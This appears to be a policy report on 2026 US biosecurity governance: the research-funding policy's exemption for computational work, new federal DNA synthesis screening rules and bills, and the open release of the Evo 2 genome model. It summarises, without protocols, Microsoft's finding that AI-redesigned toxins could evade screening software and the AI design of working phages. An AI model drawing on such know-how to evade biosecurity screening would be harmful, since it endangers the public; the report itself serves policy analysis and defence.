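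Another possible reason is that risky computation is hard to define. A model that predicts which mutations help a virus escape antibodies can also help vaccine designers prepare for them, so the danger depends on how people use it. But the drafters accepted vague terms for laboratory work and left scientists and committees to interpret them. They could have required the same kind of review for computational projects whose stated aim is to design an agent with one of the seven outcomes. The difficulty of defining risky computation is a good argument against banning it, but a weaker one against reviewing it.

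The policy applies once a team plans to make an agent. This wording fits best with the view that a design cannot hurt anyone until someone builds it. The Congressional Research Service gives this view some support, noting that AI-generated designs may not be viable. The rule works well enough when the same team designs and builds the agent, but someone else may build it, with private money or in a laboratory abroad.

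The drafters also knew that information can be dangerous by itself. Their definition of serious consequences includes an "information hazard", and the precautions they list for potentially dangerous laboratory work include cybersecurity and telling journals about a manuscript before submitting it. The policy doesn't require those precautions for a design produced on a computer, even though such a design could give an attacker the same information.

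None of this explains why a foreign partner should matter, since a design made with a Chinese laboratory is no closer to being a virus than one made without it. The exception probably carries over the general ban on life sciences research with entities of concern. That ban reflects a distrust of foreign laboratories that had been part of the American debate since the argument over US-funded bat virus studies in Wuhan, and in this part of the policy that distrust made the rule stricter.

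### Objections from both sides

Many infectious-disease researchers think the ban covers too much. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) called the line between dangerous and potentially dangerous research "ambiguous as written" and warned that the policy would weaken preparation for outbreaks. ASM's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), infection-prevention consultant Brenna Doran asked what gap another oversight committee would fill.

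*New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) reports that Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, went further, saying she thinks the policy is meant to chill all research related to infectious disease. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter controls, said the policy could be anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive", depending on how agencies apply it. His doubts are harder to dismiss as self-interest because he supports the policy's aim.

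The government presents the ban as narrow. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a page from ASPR, the federal office for health emergencies, states that the policy is not meant to impede basic or applied research and does not prohibit essential medical products. Bhattacharya (2026), in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, calls the policy the first explicit prohibition on research that can endanger American lives.

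GAO found that this kind of research had advanced knowledge of how pathogens infect people and spread, but that experts did not broadly agree on how far it had led directly to vaccines or treatments. It also found broad consensus that the research can pose biosafety and biosecurity risks. The evidence is limited because GAO relied on eleven relevant publications, a few policy reports and interviews with eight experts.

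The critics' argument about incentives is stronger. An institution that wrongly calls an experiment safe could lose five years of funding, while one that wrongly calls it dangerous loses only that experiment. Cautious administrators will therefore tend to stop work that the drafters never meant to ban. For computational research, the incentive is instead to let work proceed, because the policy sets no specific penalty for missing a dangerous design.

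That gap worries people working on biosecurity and AI. In June 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed an open letter warning that AI could erode the "knowledge barriers" that have kept biological weapons out of reach, according to Nextgov. If they are right, the design stage deserves more scrutiny than the policy gives it. But their letter called for screening DNA orders, not for reviewing computational research. Inglesby and Hanke's warning about viral genomes also concerned the field in general.

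A year earlier, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, had praised some of the 2025 order's measures in *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise*. But it also found that the order left "crucial gaps" and threatened research that protects Americans.

For now, the policy addresses the computational gap mainly through the monitoring group. It sets no deadline for the group's first meeting, gives the group no power to stop or review a project, and does not require it to publish anything. The White House science office must review the policy at least every four years, so the only fixed deadline for reconsidering the exemption is July 2030.

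## Screening orders for synthetic DNA: a disclosed flaw and a new federal rule

The White House funding policy generally does not restrict a dangerous design until someone plans to make it. For most laboratories, making it starts with an order to a company that manufactures DNA. Companies began screening these orders voluntarily in the late 2000s, and in November 2026 the White House made screening a condition of federal life-sciences funding. The new rule is stricter than the one it replaced, and its drafters treated fair competition between suppliers as a reason for it. But it came 15 months late and does not apply to buyers who use private money.

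### From order to shipment

A scientist who needs a gene can send its sequence to a supplier as a text file and receive the molecule in a vial. Screening takes place between those two events. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* and Gammack, in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, describe much the same process:

1. Software compares the order with databases of known pathogens, toxins and other "sequences of concern", meaning stretches of genetic code linked to serious harm. It can check both the DNA and the protein that the DNA would produce.
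2. The supplier checks who the customer is, whether the institution is legitimate and whether the stated purpose is plausible.
3. If the software finds a close match, an employee looks further into the customer and the intended use.
4. The company ships the order, delays it or refuses it.

If the Ohio team with the influenza model ordered a gene for one of its new variants, the software should flag the order. An employee would then see that the customer was a real university with an influenza laboratory, and the company would probably ship the gene. The supplier checks whether the customer has a good reason to hold the sequence, so screening does not replace the review of risky research, in which reviewers consider whether anyone should do the experiment.

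Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, report that many researchers consider synthesis the best place to catch misuse because it turns a digital sequence into physical material. Anyone can copy a design at almost no cost, but far fewer organisations can manufacture the DNA. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, cite a count of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide. Benchtop synthesizers weaken this control by printing DNA in the customer's own laboratory, so no supplier has to see the order.

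*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) recounts how American screening practice developed mostly in reaction to events. In 2002 scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis, which showed that the technology was dual-use. Private developers wrote the first screening software in the mid-2000s. In 2006 a buyer obtained a fragment of smallpox DNA from a commercial supplier without adequate vetting. In 2009 the leading companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium to agree on common checks. The first federal guidance, issued in 2010, was voluntary.

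Comparing orders with a database works well when a threat resembles something already in it. Gammack, who runs a DNA company, warns that AI can help people design sequences with less obvious similarities to anything in nature. Microsoft had tested that concern before he wrote.

### Fixing a flaw before publishing it

Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* traces the study to autumn 2023, when Eric Horvitz, the company's chief scientific officer, began to worry that people could use open-source AI tools to redesign toxins so that screening software would miss them. His team tested the idea in computer simulations, and most of the redesigned toxins looked capable of escaping the software, according to Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat*. The researchers did not show that the designs would be dangerous, as Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can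 make it affordable* points out. A sequence that the software misses could still be harmless if someone made it. Even so, the team had found a gap in a safeguard that suppliers relied on.

The team then told those who could repair the gap before it told the public. It worked discreetly for ten months with partners from several sectors to develop a "patch", which went to DNA companies around the world. Makers of screening software wrote and shipped fixes before the findings appeared. Bruce Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues published the study in *Science* on 2 October 2025, about two years after Horvitz first raised the problem. The fixes greatly reduced the gap but did not close it. The team reported that the updated tools caught, on average, about 97 percent of the redesigned sequences judged most likely to keep their original function.

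*Science* also added to the wait by rejecting the first submission because the description was too vague for other scientists to reproduce the work, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper. Horvitz was not surprised, since he wanted to prevent the wrong people from reproducing it. The journal needed enough detail for readers to check the claims, but that detail could also have helped an attacker.

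Microsoft and the journal solved this with managed access, leaving the sensitive data and software out of the public paper and placing them with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva. Applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and how they intend to use the material, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. The system has several levels of access, so IBBIS can decide how much to share with each person. Microsoft also gave IBBIS an endowment to store and distribute the material permanently. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes this as the first time, to the company's knowledge, that a leading scientific journal formally endorsed tiered access for hazardous information.

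The arrangement provided the controlled access that the US government had lacked during the H5N1 dispute. This is encouraging but hard to copy, because Microsoft paid for it and few university laboratories can afford to pay someone to control access. The case was also commercially easy for Microsoft, because the flaw was in other companies' software and Microsoft had no product to withdraw and would not fall behind competitors by waiting.

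The patch could help only suppliers that screen their orders. According to Zakaria and colleagues, only a small fraction of known suppliers have screening that outsiders can identify, though others may screen without disclosing it. A researcher who reports a flaw cannot make a company install the fix, but a government can at least make it a condition of selling to the scientists it funds.

### Eighteen months without a settled rule

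The Biden White House had tried to do this in April 2024, when its science office, OSTP, issued the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024). President Biden had ordered the framework in his executive order on AI, and OSTP presented it as a way to manage AI's risks "so that we can seize its benefits". Its main condition, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, was that recipients of federal life-sciences money had to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, from suppliers that followed the framework.

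*A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* describes two stages of requirements. From 26 April 2025, suppliers would screen sequences of 200 nucleotides or more against federal lists of dangerous agents and check the customers who placed any flagged orders. From 13 October 2026, they would screen sequences as short as 50 nucleotides. They would also look for sequences that contribute to disease or toxicity, even if not from a listed agent, and for short pieces that a customer might later join together.

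Nine days after the first stage was due to begin, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave the science office 90 days, until 3 August 2025, to revise or replace the framework. The replacement appeared on 5 November 2026.

In the meantime, it was unclear which rule applied. Mehta and Hopkins write that the framework's standing was in doubt because Trump had withdrawn Biden's AI order. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes the framework as already scrapped by the administration. Yet Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, a legal commentary from 2 October, expected the stricter stage to take effect on 13 October. He noted that the government had promised guidance before that date but had not issued it. A supplier that spent money preparing for the October deadline could have been competing against one that believed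 the framework no longer applied.

There is little evidence that competitiveness caused the delay. ChinaTalk writes that biosecurity "largely fell off their radar", and Mehta and Hopkins report that cuts to staff and budgets had stalled biosecurity work at the health department. Both explanations suggest neglect more than a decision to protect industry. DNA companies were also asking for rules at the time, so an official who wanted to please them had a reason to finish sooner.

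### What suppliers and buyers must do

The new policy, NSTM-6, is titled National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes its main terms. Anyone who receives federal life-sciences money, directly or through another recipient, must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, as well as benchtop synthesizers, from certified "Adherent Suppliers." To qualify, a supplier must verify its customers, report flagged orders, keep records for at least eight years, and run every order of 50 or more nucleotides through approved screening software.

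The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, decides which software qualifies. It must write the standards and maintain both the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them. It must also test the software and the suppliers as an attacker would ("red-teaming"). Under the earlier system, suppliers largely vouched for themselves.

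| | 2024 framework, first stage | 2024 framework, second stage | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | Planned for 26 April 2025 | Planned for 13 October 2026 | In phases, with full force in October 2027 |
| Shortest sequence covered | 200 nucleotides | 50 nucleotides | 50 nucleotides |
| What counts as a concern | Agents and toxins on federal lists | Also other sequences that contribute to disease or toxicity | Sequences that NIST identifies with its list and algorithm |
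| Evidence that screening works | Mostly the supplier's own word | Mostly the supplier's own word | NIST tests of software and suppliers |
| Benchtop machines | Rules on who may sell and buy them | Rules on who may sell and buy them | The machine must also refuse jobs that approved software has not cleared |

The rules for benchtop machines probably change the most. The 2024 framework covered the sale, but a buyer who passed the checks could then print sequences without further screening by a supplier. A machine sold under the new policy must get approval for each job, and limited offline use must meet conditions that NIST has verified.

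Reporting will also become more uniform. Approved screening systems will send flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers will report concerns they cannot resolve. The penalties, including the loss of federal funding, resemble those in the research policy. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, which gives universities a strong reason to control purchasing centrally. Kevin Esvelt, a biosecurity researcher at MIT, expects the policy to give university biosafety officers much more work, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of *Science*'s reporting.

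In the same article, Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. It is, but it may delay screening from 50 nucleotides, which would have begun in October 2026 under the old framework. The new policy phases in its requirements over 340 days, so federally funded buyers may wait up to a year longer for the same threshold, in return for better proof that the screening works.

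Publishing that proof in full, with every NIST red-team result, would help scientists choose trustworthy suppliers but also show attackers which ones to try. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, argue in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* for "strategic ambiguity", meaning that policies and disclosures should leave a bad actor unsure which supplier might let an order through. This is a sound reason to withhold individual weaknesses, but a less convincing reason to withhold overall results, since NIST could publish the share of suppliers that passed without naming those that failed.

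### Buyers and orders outside the rule

Executive Order 14292 was also meant to extend screening to research without federal funding. Such research makes up an estimated 25 percent of human pathogen research in the United States, according to *A risk-based framework*. The new policy only "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", and NTI found no plan or enforcement mechanism to support this.

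If the Ohio team works at a university with federal grants, it has to order its influenza gene from a certified supplier, but a privately funded start-up can order the same gene from a company that does no screening. The rule makes no one responsible for checking whether the start-up is legitimate. Suppliers with both kinds of customers may decide to screen everyone, and Esvelt hopes the policy will push them to do so. Those that sell only to privately funded buyers have little reason to pay for screening.

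This gap narrows the rule considerably. The government enforces the policy through conditions on federal grants and would need stronger legal authority to impose a duty on every supplier, so the gap does not show that the White House put industry ahead of safety.

Other gaps affect federally funded laboratories too. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that the rules for benchtop synthesizers apply to new machines, but many older ones are already in use. The government encourages manufacturers to buy these back or offer trade-ins, but does not require it. Scientists can also alter DNA without ordering it from scratch. Esvelt worries about orders shorter than 50 nucleotides, particularly if a customer spreads them over several suppliers that cannot see one another's sales. Eight years of records could help investigators trace such purchases afterwards, but would not prevent them.

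### Competition as a reason to regulate

Gammack writes that screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally makes a company turn away a sale. A supplier that skips it can win that business. NTI notes that the preamble to the federal policy also describes responsible firms that have had to compete against those without safeguards. When screening is voluntary, only careful companies pay for it, even though one careless sale could damage the whole industry.

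Gronvall made a related argument years earlier in a report by KBIA, a public radio station in Missouri. The price of making genes was falling quickly, but the cost of screening stayed roughly fixed because a highly paid employee had to spend time on near matches. Screening therefore made up a growing share of the price. She proposed that all federally funded researchers buy from suppliers that follow the guidelines, so that screening would become a commercial advantage. The 2026 policy does roughly that by letting only certified companies sell to laboratories with federal life-sciences money.

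Supporters also argue that screening would help American industry. AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* presents universal screening as protection for the industry. Mehta and Hopkins think it could also create exports. Nearly all the independent companies that sell screening services to DNA suppliers are American, and strict rules at home would give them early customers. Mehta and Hopkins compare this with pharmaceutical testing, where demanding US standards helped American testing companies succeed abroad.

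This argument is the opposite of the usual complaint that rules slow a country down. It is plausible partly because the people making it would bear the cost. But established suppliers also gain when a rule shuts out cheaper rivals, so their support does not prove that the rule is well designed. The export argument is more speculative because many countries do not yet require DNA screening, whereas drug companies must satisfy foreign regulators that demand testing.

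### Small companies and foreign suppliers

The salaries of screening staff are a fixed cost that weighs most on small and new suppliers, which have fewer orders to spread it over. Mehta and Hopkins warn of regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to suit themselves and keep newcomers out. They suggest that small suppliers buy screening as a service instead of building their own systems, and that NIST set clear public standards so that several services can compete. They also caution that requiring outside screening before good tests and enough providers exist could shrink the market.

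Customers could also suffer if certification leaves them with fewer suppliers and higher prices. Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030 include low cost and little friction for legitimate buyers. It also wants more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Those goals could conflict in the policy's first years, when suppliers will be paying for new systems and NIST will still be approving them.

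The risk that buyers will go abroad depends on who they are. Federally funded scientists gain nothing by ordering from an uncertified foreign company, because the purchase would break their funding conditions. Private buyers have no need to go abroad yet, since they can legally use American suppliers that don't screen. The risk would grow if Congress extended the screening requirement to the whole domestic market. ChinaTalk estimates that China has about 34 percent of the world's DNA suppliers and warns that customers could order from more permissive countries.

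Mehta and Hopkins are more optimistic because American buyers account for 30 to 40 percent of global purchases. Foreign companies that want those customers would have to meet American standards, and they think this could reduce the risk from roughly half of global orders. Large Chinese suppliers, including BGI, have already joined the industry consortium and attested to screening. But a small company that never sells to Americans would not have to meet those standards, and a determined attacker needs only one willing supplier. The European Union's proposal to require screening would help by covering another large market.

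### The open letter and the two bills

The June 2026 letter that Altman and Amodei signed called on Congress to make screening mandatory for DNA orders and synthesis equipment. Two think tanks, the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) and the Institute for Progress, organised the letter. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists other signatories, including the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, Nobel laureates, security experts from both parties and leaders of American DNA manufacturers.

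The full text, reproduced in GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), is more careful than many warnings about AI. The signatories accept that evidence of present danger is "genuinely mixed" and base their case on how fast AI is improving. They also argue that screening makes sense whatever one thinks of AI. They want suppliers to keep records of orders and sequences so that investigators can trace a threat that gets past screening, including one assembled from pieces that look harmless separately.

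It was easy for AI executives to ask for screening because it costs their own companies little. As ChinaTalk observes, the burden falls mainly on DNA suppliers. A law requiring AI developers to test or withhold their biological tools would cost them much more. The DNA manufacturers' signatures matter more because those companies would have to do the screening.

Two bills would turn some of this into law. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, in January 2026. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* summarises its provisions:

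- The Commerce Department would require gene synthesis suppliers to screen orders and customers.
- NIST would run a "sandbox", a controlled setting for trying out biosecurity tools.
- The government would review all its biosecurity powers, then plan how to simplify oversight and fill the gaps.

The bill would allow fines of up to $500,000 for an individual and $750,000 for an organisation, according to text quoted in Fleetwood's *Congress Introduces Bill to Federally Control DNA Used to Create Pandemic Pathogens*. In a press release, Cotton promised both protection from dangerous orders and "American leadership in biosecurity", again making competitiveness a reason for the rule.

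A later bill, H.R. 10197, is meant to improve the security of nucleic acid synthesis "in interstate and foreign commerce", according to Policy Soup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Its bipartisan sponsors introduced it on 31 August, and it went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. ChinaTalk describes a House bill from Republican August Pfluger and Democrat Chrissy Houlahan, apparently the same one, as narrower than the Senate's.

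NTI sees strengths in both bills and wants their sponsors to combine them. Its preferred law would cover every supplier, reseller and benchtop synthesizer manufacturer, whether or not the customer has federal money. Commerce would issue binding rules within a year and review them every two years, and NIST would test screening software against AI-designed sequences. NTI is aiming for early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Bills not passed by then expire, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

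California legislators are considering a similar requirement in Assembly Bill 1864. Gammack welcomes it but thinks different rules in each state would be hard to administer and easy to avoid. The open letter's signatories also prefer a national standard but encourage states to consider requirements based on existing federal and industry guidelines.

### Paying for the tests

Both the federal policy and NTI's proposed law depend on NIST, which has some of the groundwork in place. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium, a research and industry group, reported that NIST's set of test sequences worked well and that companies generally supported its pass-fail standards (EBRC, 2025). The consortium wanted the definition of a dangerous sequence to move beyond lists of named organisms within 18 months, and it asked the government to fund NIST for this work.

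The 2026 policy gives NIST the task but makes its duties "subject to the availability of funding". Endy warns that the agency has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money. NIST will also have to keep updating its tests after the first certificates are issued, because Microsoft's study found a weakness in tools that suppliers were already using, and new AI models may expose others.

A shortage of money at NIST would quickly affect laboratories. Federally funded scientists must buy from certified suppliers, and suppliers cannot be certified without software that NIST has verified. If NIST falls behind, the government will have to postpone the requirement, accept weaker checks or leave researchers with too few places to buy DNA. Having too few suppliers would slow the science that the Genesis Mission is meant to speed up, and would give critics of the rule a competitiveness argument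 they do not have now.

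## Evo 2 and the release of AI models trained on genomes

Screening catches a dangerous sequence when someone orders the DNA. A developer can act earlier, by limiting what an AI model learns about dangerous organisms or who can use it. In the United States, developers mostly decide this for themselves, because the federal funding rules largely exempt computer-only research. For Evo 2, a biological AI model from February 2025, the Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in Palo Alto, kept the most worrying viruses out of the training data but let anyone download the model.

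### How a genome language model learns

A genome language model learns from DNA roughly as a chatbot's model learns from text. *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* explains that Evo 2 learns by predicting the next nucleotide. The training software shows the model a stretch of DNA, compares its prediction with the real nucleotide, and adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, to improve later predictions. After enough repetitions, the model learns patterns such as where genes begin and end, even though nobody has labelled the genes.

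Scientists can use Evo 2 to look for harmful mutations in an existing sequence, because mutations that the model rates as very unlikely are often harmful. In tests on BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, it was over 90 percent accurate at separating benign mutations from potentially harmful ones, according to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025). Scientists can also give the model the start of a genome and have it generate the rest.

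The two original versions of Evo 2 have 7 billion and 40 billion parameters. Arc trained the larger one on 9.3 trillion nucleotides from more than 128,000 whole genomes and from mixed DNA collected in the environment. Training took several months on over 2,000 Nvidia chips. The model can process a million nucleotides at once, more than the whole genome of some simple bacteria.

### What Arc left out and what it released

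Arc's scientists removed the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, from Evo 2's training data. They kept bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues write in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* that the purpose was to avoid spreading the ability to design viruses that cause human disease. Outside experts had raised concerns about misuse after Arc released the earlier Evo 1, and Arc worked with them on the new model's safeguards.

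The team then checked whether the exclusion had worked. Evo 2 predicted the genomes of eukaryotic viruses poorly. Its scores for mutations in human virus proteins did not correlate with how well those proteins function in experiments. When testers tried to get it to write such proteins, the results were close to random. These results are encouraging, but they describe the model as Arc released it. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports later tests in which data exclusion proved insufficient on its own.

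Arc released everything else under an open-source licence: both sets of weights, the code for training and running the model, and the training data. It also set up a website where people can use Evo 2 without installing it. The exclusion made such an open release easier to defend. But if the exclusion turns out to be too weak, Arc cannot make anyone switch to a safer version.

Excluding the data also limits scientific research, because a model that performs poorly on human viruses is of little help to someone designing a vaccine against one.

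### Sixteen working viruses

On 6 August 2026, *Science* published an experiment in which AI-written genomes produced working viruses. The chemical engineer Brian Hie led the team, which came from Stanford and Arc. Sceptics can no longer object, as they could soon after Evo 2's launch, that nobody has built any of its genomes and tested them in living cells.

The team started from phiX174, a phage with 11 genes that infects the bacterium *E. coli*. Evo 1 and Evo 2 generated thousands of candidate genomes, which the researchers filtered down to 302, according to Watson's *KI-generierte Viren funktionieren im Labor* (2026). They managed to synthesise and assemble 285 of them. Sixteen yielded phages that reproduced and killed bacteria, according to Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026). Some of the sixteen killed bacteria better than phiX174, and a mixture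 of the new phages worked against *E. coli* strains that had become resistant to phiX174.

Scientists have long been able to manufacture the genomes of known viruses (Zimmer, 2026), so the new step is using AI to write new ones. *Scientists design AI viruses unknown in nature* (Financial Express) reports that some of the phages differ from their closest natural relative by 67 to 392 mutations, and one may be different enough to count as a new species. Simon Clarke, a microbiologist at the University of Reading, called the data "excellent quality" in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*.

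About one design in eighteen worked, which is enough for a laboratory that can test a few hundred. The genome's small size is more reassuring than the low success rate. The phage has only eleven genes, so success with it gives little indication of whether the same approach would work for a larger and more complicated virus.

As precautions, the researchers worked only with phages, used a strain of *E. coli* that does not cause disease, and relied on models trained without the viruses that infect people, animals or plants. In their paper, they urge others to "consult both safety and security professionals", according to Common Dreams.

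Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke, whose warning about missing governance was published with the study, did not think such precautions were enough. They cautioned that people could also use the technology to make phages with no therapeutic purpose, according to CIDRAP's *AI-created bacteriophage overcame resistant bacterial strains, but experts emphasize need for safeguards*. They also called for a legal requirement to screen DNA orders. The White House policy of November 2026 only partly met this demand.

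Their criticism applies less to this experiment than to future ones by other developers. No federal rule required Arc to remove the viruses from its data, and another developer may decide to keep them. Filippa Lentzos, who studies biosecurity at King's College London, told Scientific American that rules for laboratories and dangerous pathogens already exist, and that the challenge is to connect them to "the new upstream capability to design biology digitally". Two proposals from 2026 try to do this, one by checking the people who use a model and the other by controlling its training data.

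### Checking who uses the model

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, a proposal the Nuclear Threat Initiative published in January 2026, sorts models into four levels of risk (Carter and Butchello, 2026). It also distinguishes between two ways of sharing a model. A developer can hand over the whole model, including the weights, or keep the model on its own computers and let people send requests through an application programming interface (API). With an API, the developer can watch for unusual patterns of use, screen requests and cut off users. People who have the whole model can use it without oversight and remove its safeguards.

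| Risk level | Example | Who may download the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | A model that predicts whether a protein will bind to other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A broad model of proteins or genomes that nobody has validated in the laboratory | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | A model that redesigns a common gene-therapy virus to avoid existing immunity | Legitimate users with a reason | Identifiable, legitimate users |
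| 4, high | A model trained on high-risk pathogens and validated with new experimental data | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Legitimate users with a reason |

The checks get stricter as the risk rises. For the full model at level 2, an institutional email address and a plausible affiliation may be enough. At level 3, someone might video call the applicant or look at a government identity card, then check for publications or other links to science. At level 4, the applicant must also document the project, for example with a grant, and the developer may call a colleague to confirm it. DNA suppliers often ask for more than the level 4 checks when a customer orders a pathogen's genes.

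Carter and Butchello do not rate Evo 2, but their example for level 2 fits the model at launch. Under their framework, anyone could have used it on Arc's website, but people who wanted the weights would have had to identify themselves. The phage experiment could raise the rating, because laboratory success with unfamiliar designs is one of the factors that can move a model to a higher level. However, the experiment succeeded with viruses that infect only bacteria.

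The framework is sensibly proportionate, since most tools would face few checks or none, but it is weaker on enforcement. Developers rate their own models, usually without a biosecurity expert, and have an interest in a low rating. At level 2, a licence would require users to share the model only with other legitimate users. But a few thousand people might hold copies, and any one of them could post the weights publicly.

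### Checking what goes into the model

Bloomfield and colleagues would restrict some biological data before anyone trains a model on it. Computing power and code are becoming easier to get, but new experimental data on pathogens is still expensive and takes expertise to produce. They therefore propose five Biosecurity Data Levels, from 0 to 4. Most biological data would stay at level 0, with no restrictions.

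For example, a research team that studies bird flu on poultry farms might keep adding to one dataset. The level of each new part would depend on its contents.

| What the team adds | Level | Who may use it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genomes of harmless bacteria from the birds | 0 | Anyone | The lead scientist classifies the data and a committee reviews the decision; nobody vets users |
| Genomes of the flu viruses | 1 | Registered users, with a log of access | As above, and the data provider admits users |
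| Results on which animals the viruses can infect | 2 | Users with accredited identities | As above, and the data provider confirms who they are |
| Results on how a strain that can infect people spreads or resists treatment | 3 | Users with an approved purpose, inside a secure computing environment | The committee or a national board reviews the classification; the environment's operator approves the use |
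| Results on variants that spread better than any natural strain | 4 | Users who pass screening beforehand, inside a secure environment | Probably the national board; the operator admits users |

The lead scientist would classify the data before collecting it, and an institutional or regional committee would have to respond by a fixed deadline. Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules and review the more worrying kinds of experiment. Bloomfield and colleagues do not tie the Board's reviews to particular levels, so its placement in the table's last two rows is an inference. Scientists could appeal rulings to an independent body.

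In the secure environment, scientists bring their code to the data and take away only checked results. If they train a model there on the most hazardous data, its weights have to stay inside, so it could never become open-weight. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that other models would be safer to release if the dangerous data were under control, so their proposal could protect open release in most of biology.

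Unlike the White House research policy, the rules would cover every scientist, including those with private money. They would also be more specific. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise earlier policies for asking scientists what they could "reasonably" anticipate, and want the Board to name virus families, data types and quantities. Restrictions would lift for a pathogen causing a serious outbreak, because fast sharing then saves lives.

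The paper acknowledges that the levels are still partly guesswork. They are based on the assumption that training a model on measurements of what a virus does is more dangerous than training it on the virus's bare sequence. If models can learn the same things from plainer data, the boundaries between levels will have to change. The plan also covers only new data, so data that is already public would stay public. Scientists also have reason to worry about delay, since the National Institutes of Health committees that already screen requests for human genetic data can take months.

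The scheme depends on a board that does not currently exist. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that if Congress is slow, funding agencies could start with their own rules, as the NIH once did for research on human subjects.

### AlphaFold 3 and the other reason for keeping a model closed

Developers also restrict models for reasons unrelated to safety. When *Nature* published the paper on AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's model of molecular structure, in May 2024, the company offered a free web server but withheld the code. Many scientists protested that they could not check the work or build on it. In November, the company gave academics access to the code and let them apply for the weights.

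DeepMind published its approach to biosecurity with the launch. It also had a commercial motive, because its sister company Isomorphic Labs designs drugs and stood to gain if competitors could not use the model freely. Either reason would have led to the same closed release, so an outsider could not tell from the release alone how much each mattered.

According to Carter and Butchello, anyone can use a version of AlphaFold 3 through the server, while people with an academic or other noncommercial affiliation can download the weights. This affiliation requirement would exclude a careful drug company and admit a careless academic, so it protects a market better than it protects the public. It still has some safety value because the developer learns who has the weights.

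The same confusion appears elsewhere. Carter and Butchello interviewed people at six organisations that had tried or considered managed access. One, a small foundation that shares datasets for training biological AI, limits access mainly so that the scientists who made the data can publish first. It removes known pathogen and toxin sequences as a separate step.

This makes it hard to say how common safeguards are. A registration page may exist for safety, sales or an embargo. The Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe published in September 2025, focuses on what a tool could do if misused. Its rubric covers eight kinds of tool, from those that design viral vectors (viruses adapted to carry genes) to those that automate experiments. Developers can use it to judge whether a tool needs safeguards.

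Few developers have got much further than that. Carter and Butchello found that the companies and laboratories with enough money had assessed their own tools, but each in its own way and with no agreed method for turning an assessment into a risk level. Three of the six organisations they interviewed had not settled on a system of access. These organisations were already interested in the subject, so the field as a whole has probably done less.

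### The case for open release

The scientific argument for openness is that other people can find out what a model gets wrong. *Probing 3D Chromatin Structure Awareness in Evo2 DNA Language Model* (2026) tested whether Evo 2 had learned how DNA folds inside a cell, which affects which genes are active. It found that the model had not, since it could not tell the sequences that organise the folding from random controls. This matters to anyone planning to use Evo 2 to edit genomes without disturbing their structure.

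Carter and Butchello accept that reviewers and other scientists sometimes need the code, data and weights, and would count this as a legitimate reason for access. An API might also have been enough for the folding test, which relied on Evo 2's scores and the sequences it generated, but it would be less useful to scientists who want to rebuild the model. Arc Institute's *Evo 2* describes one group that condensed Evo 2 into a smaller tool for studying folding, cutting the time and memory needed by a factor of 500.

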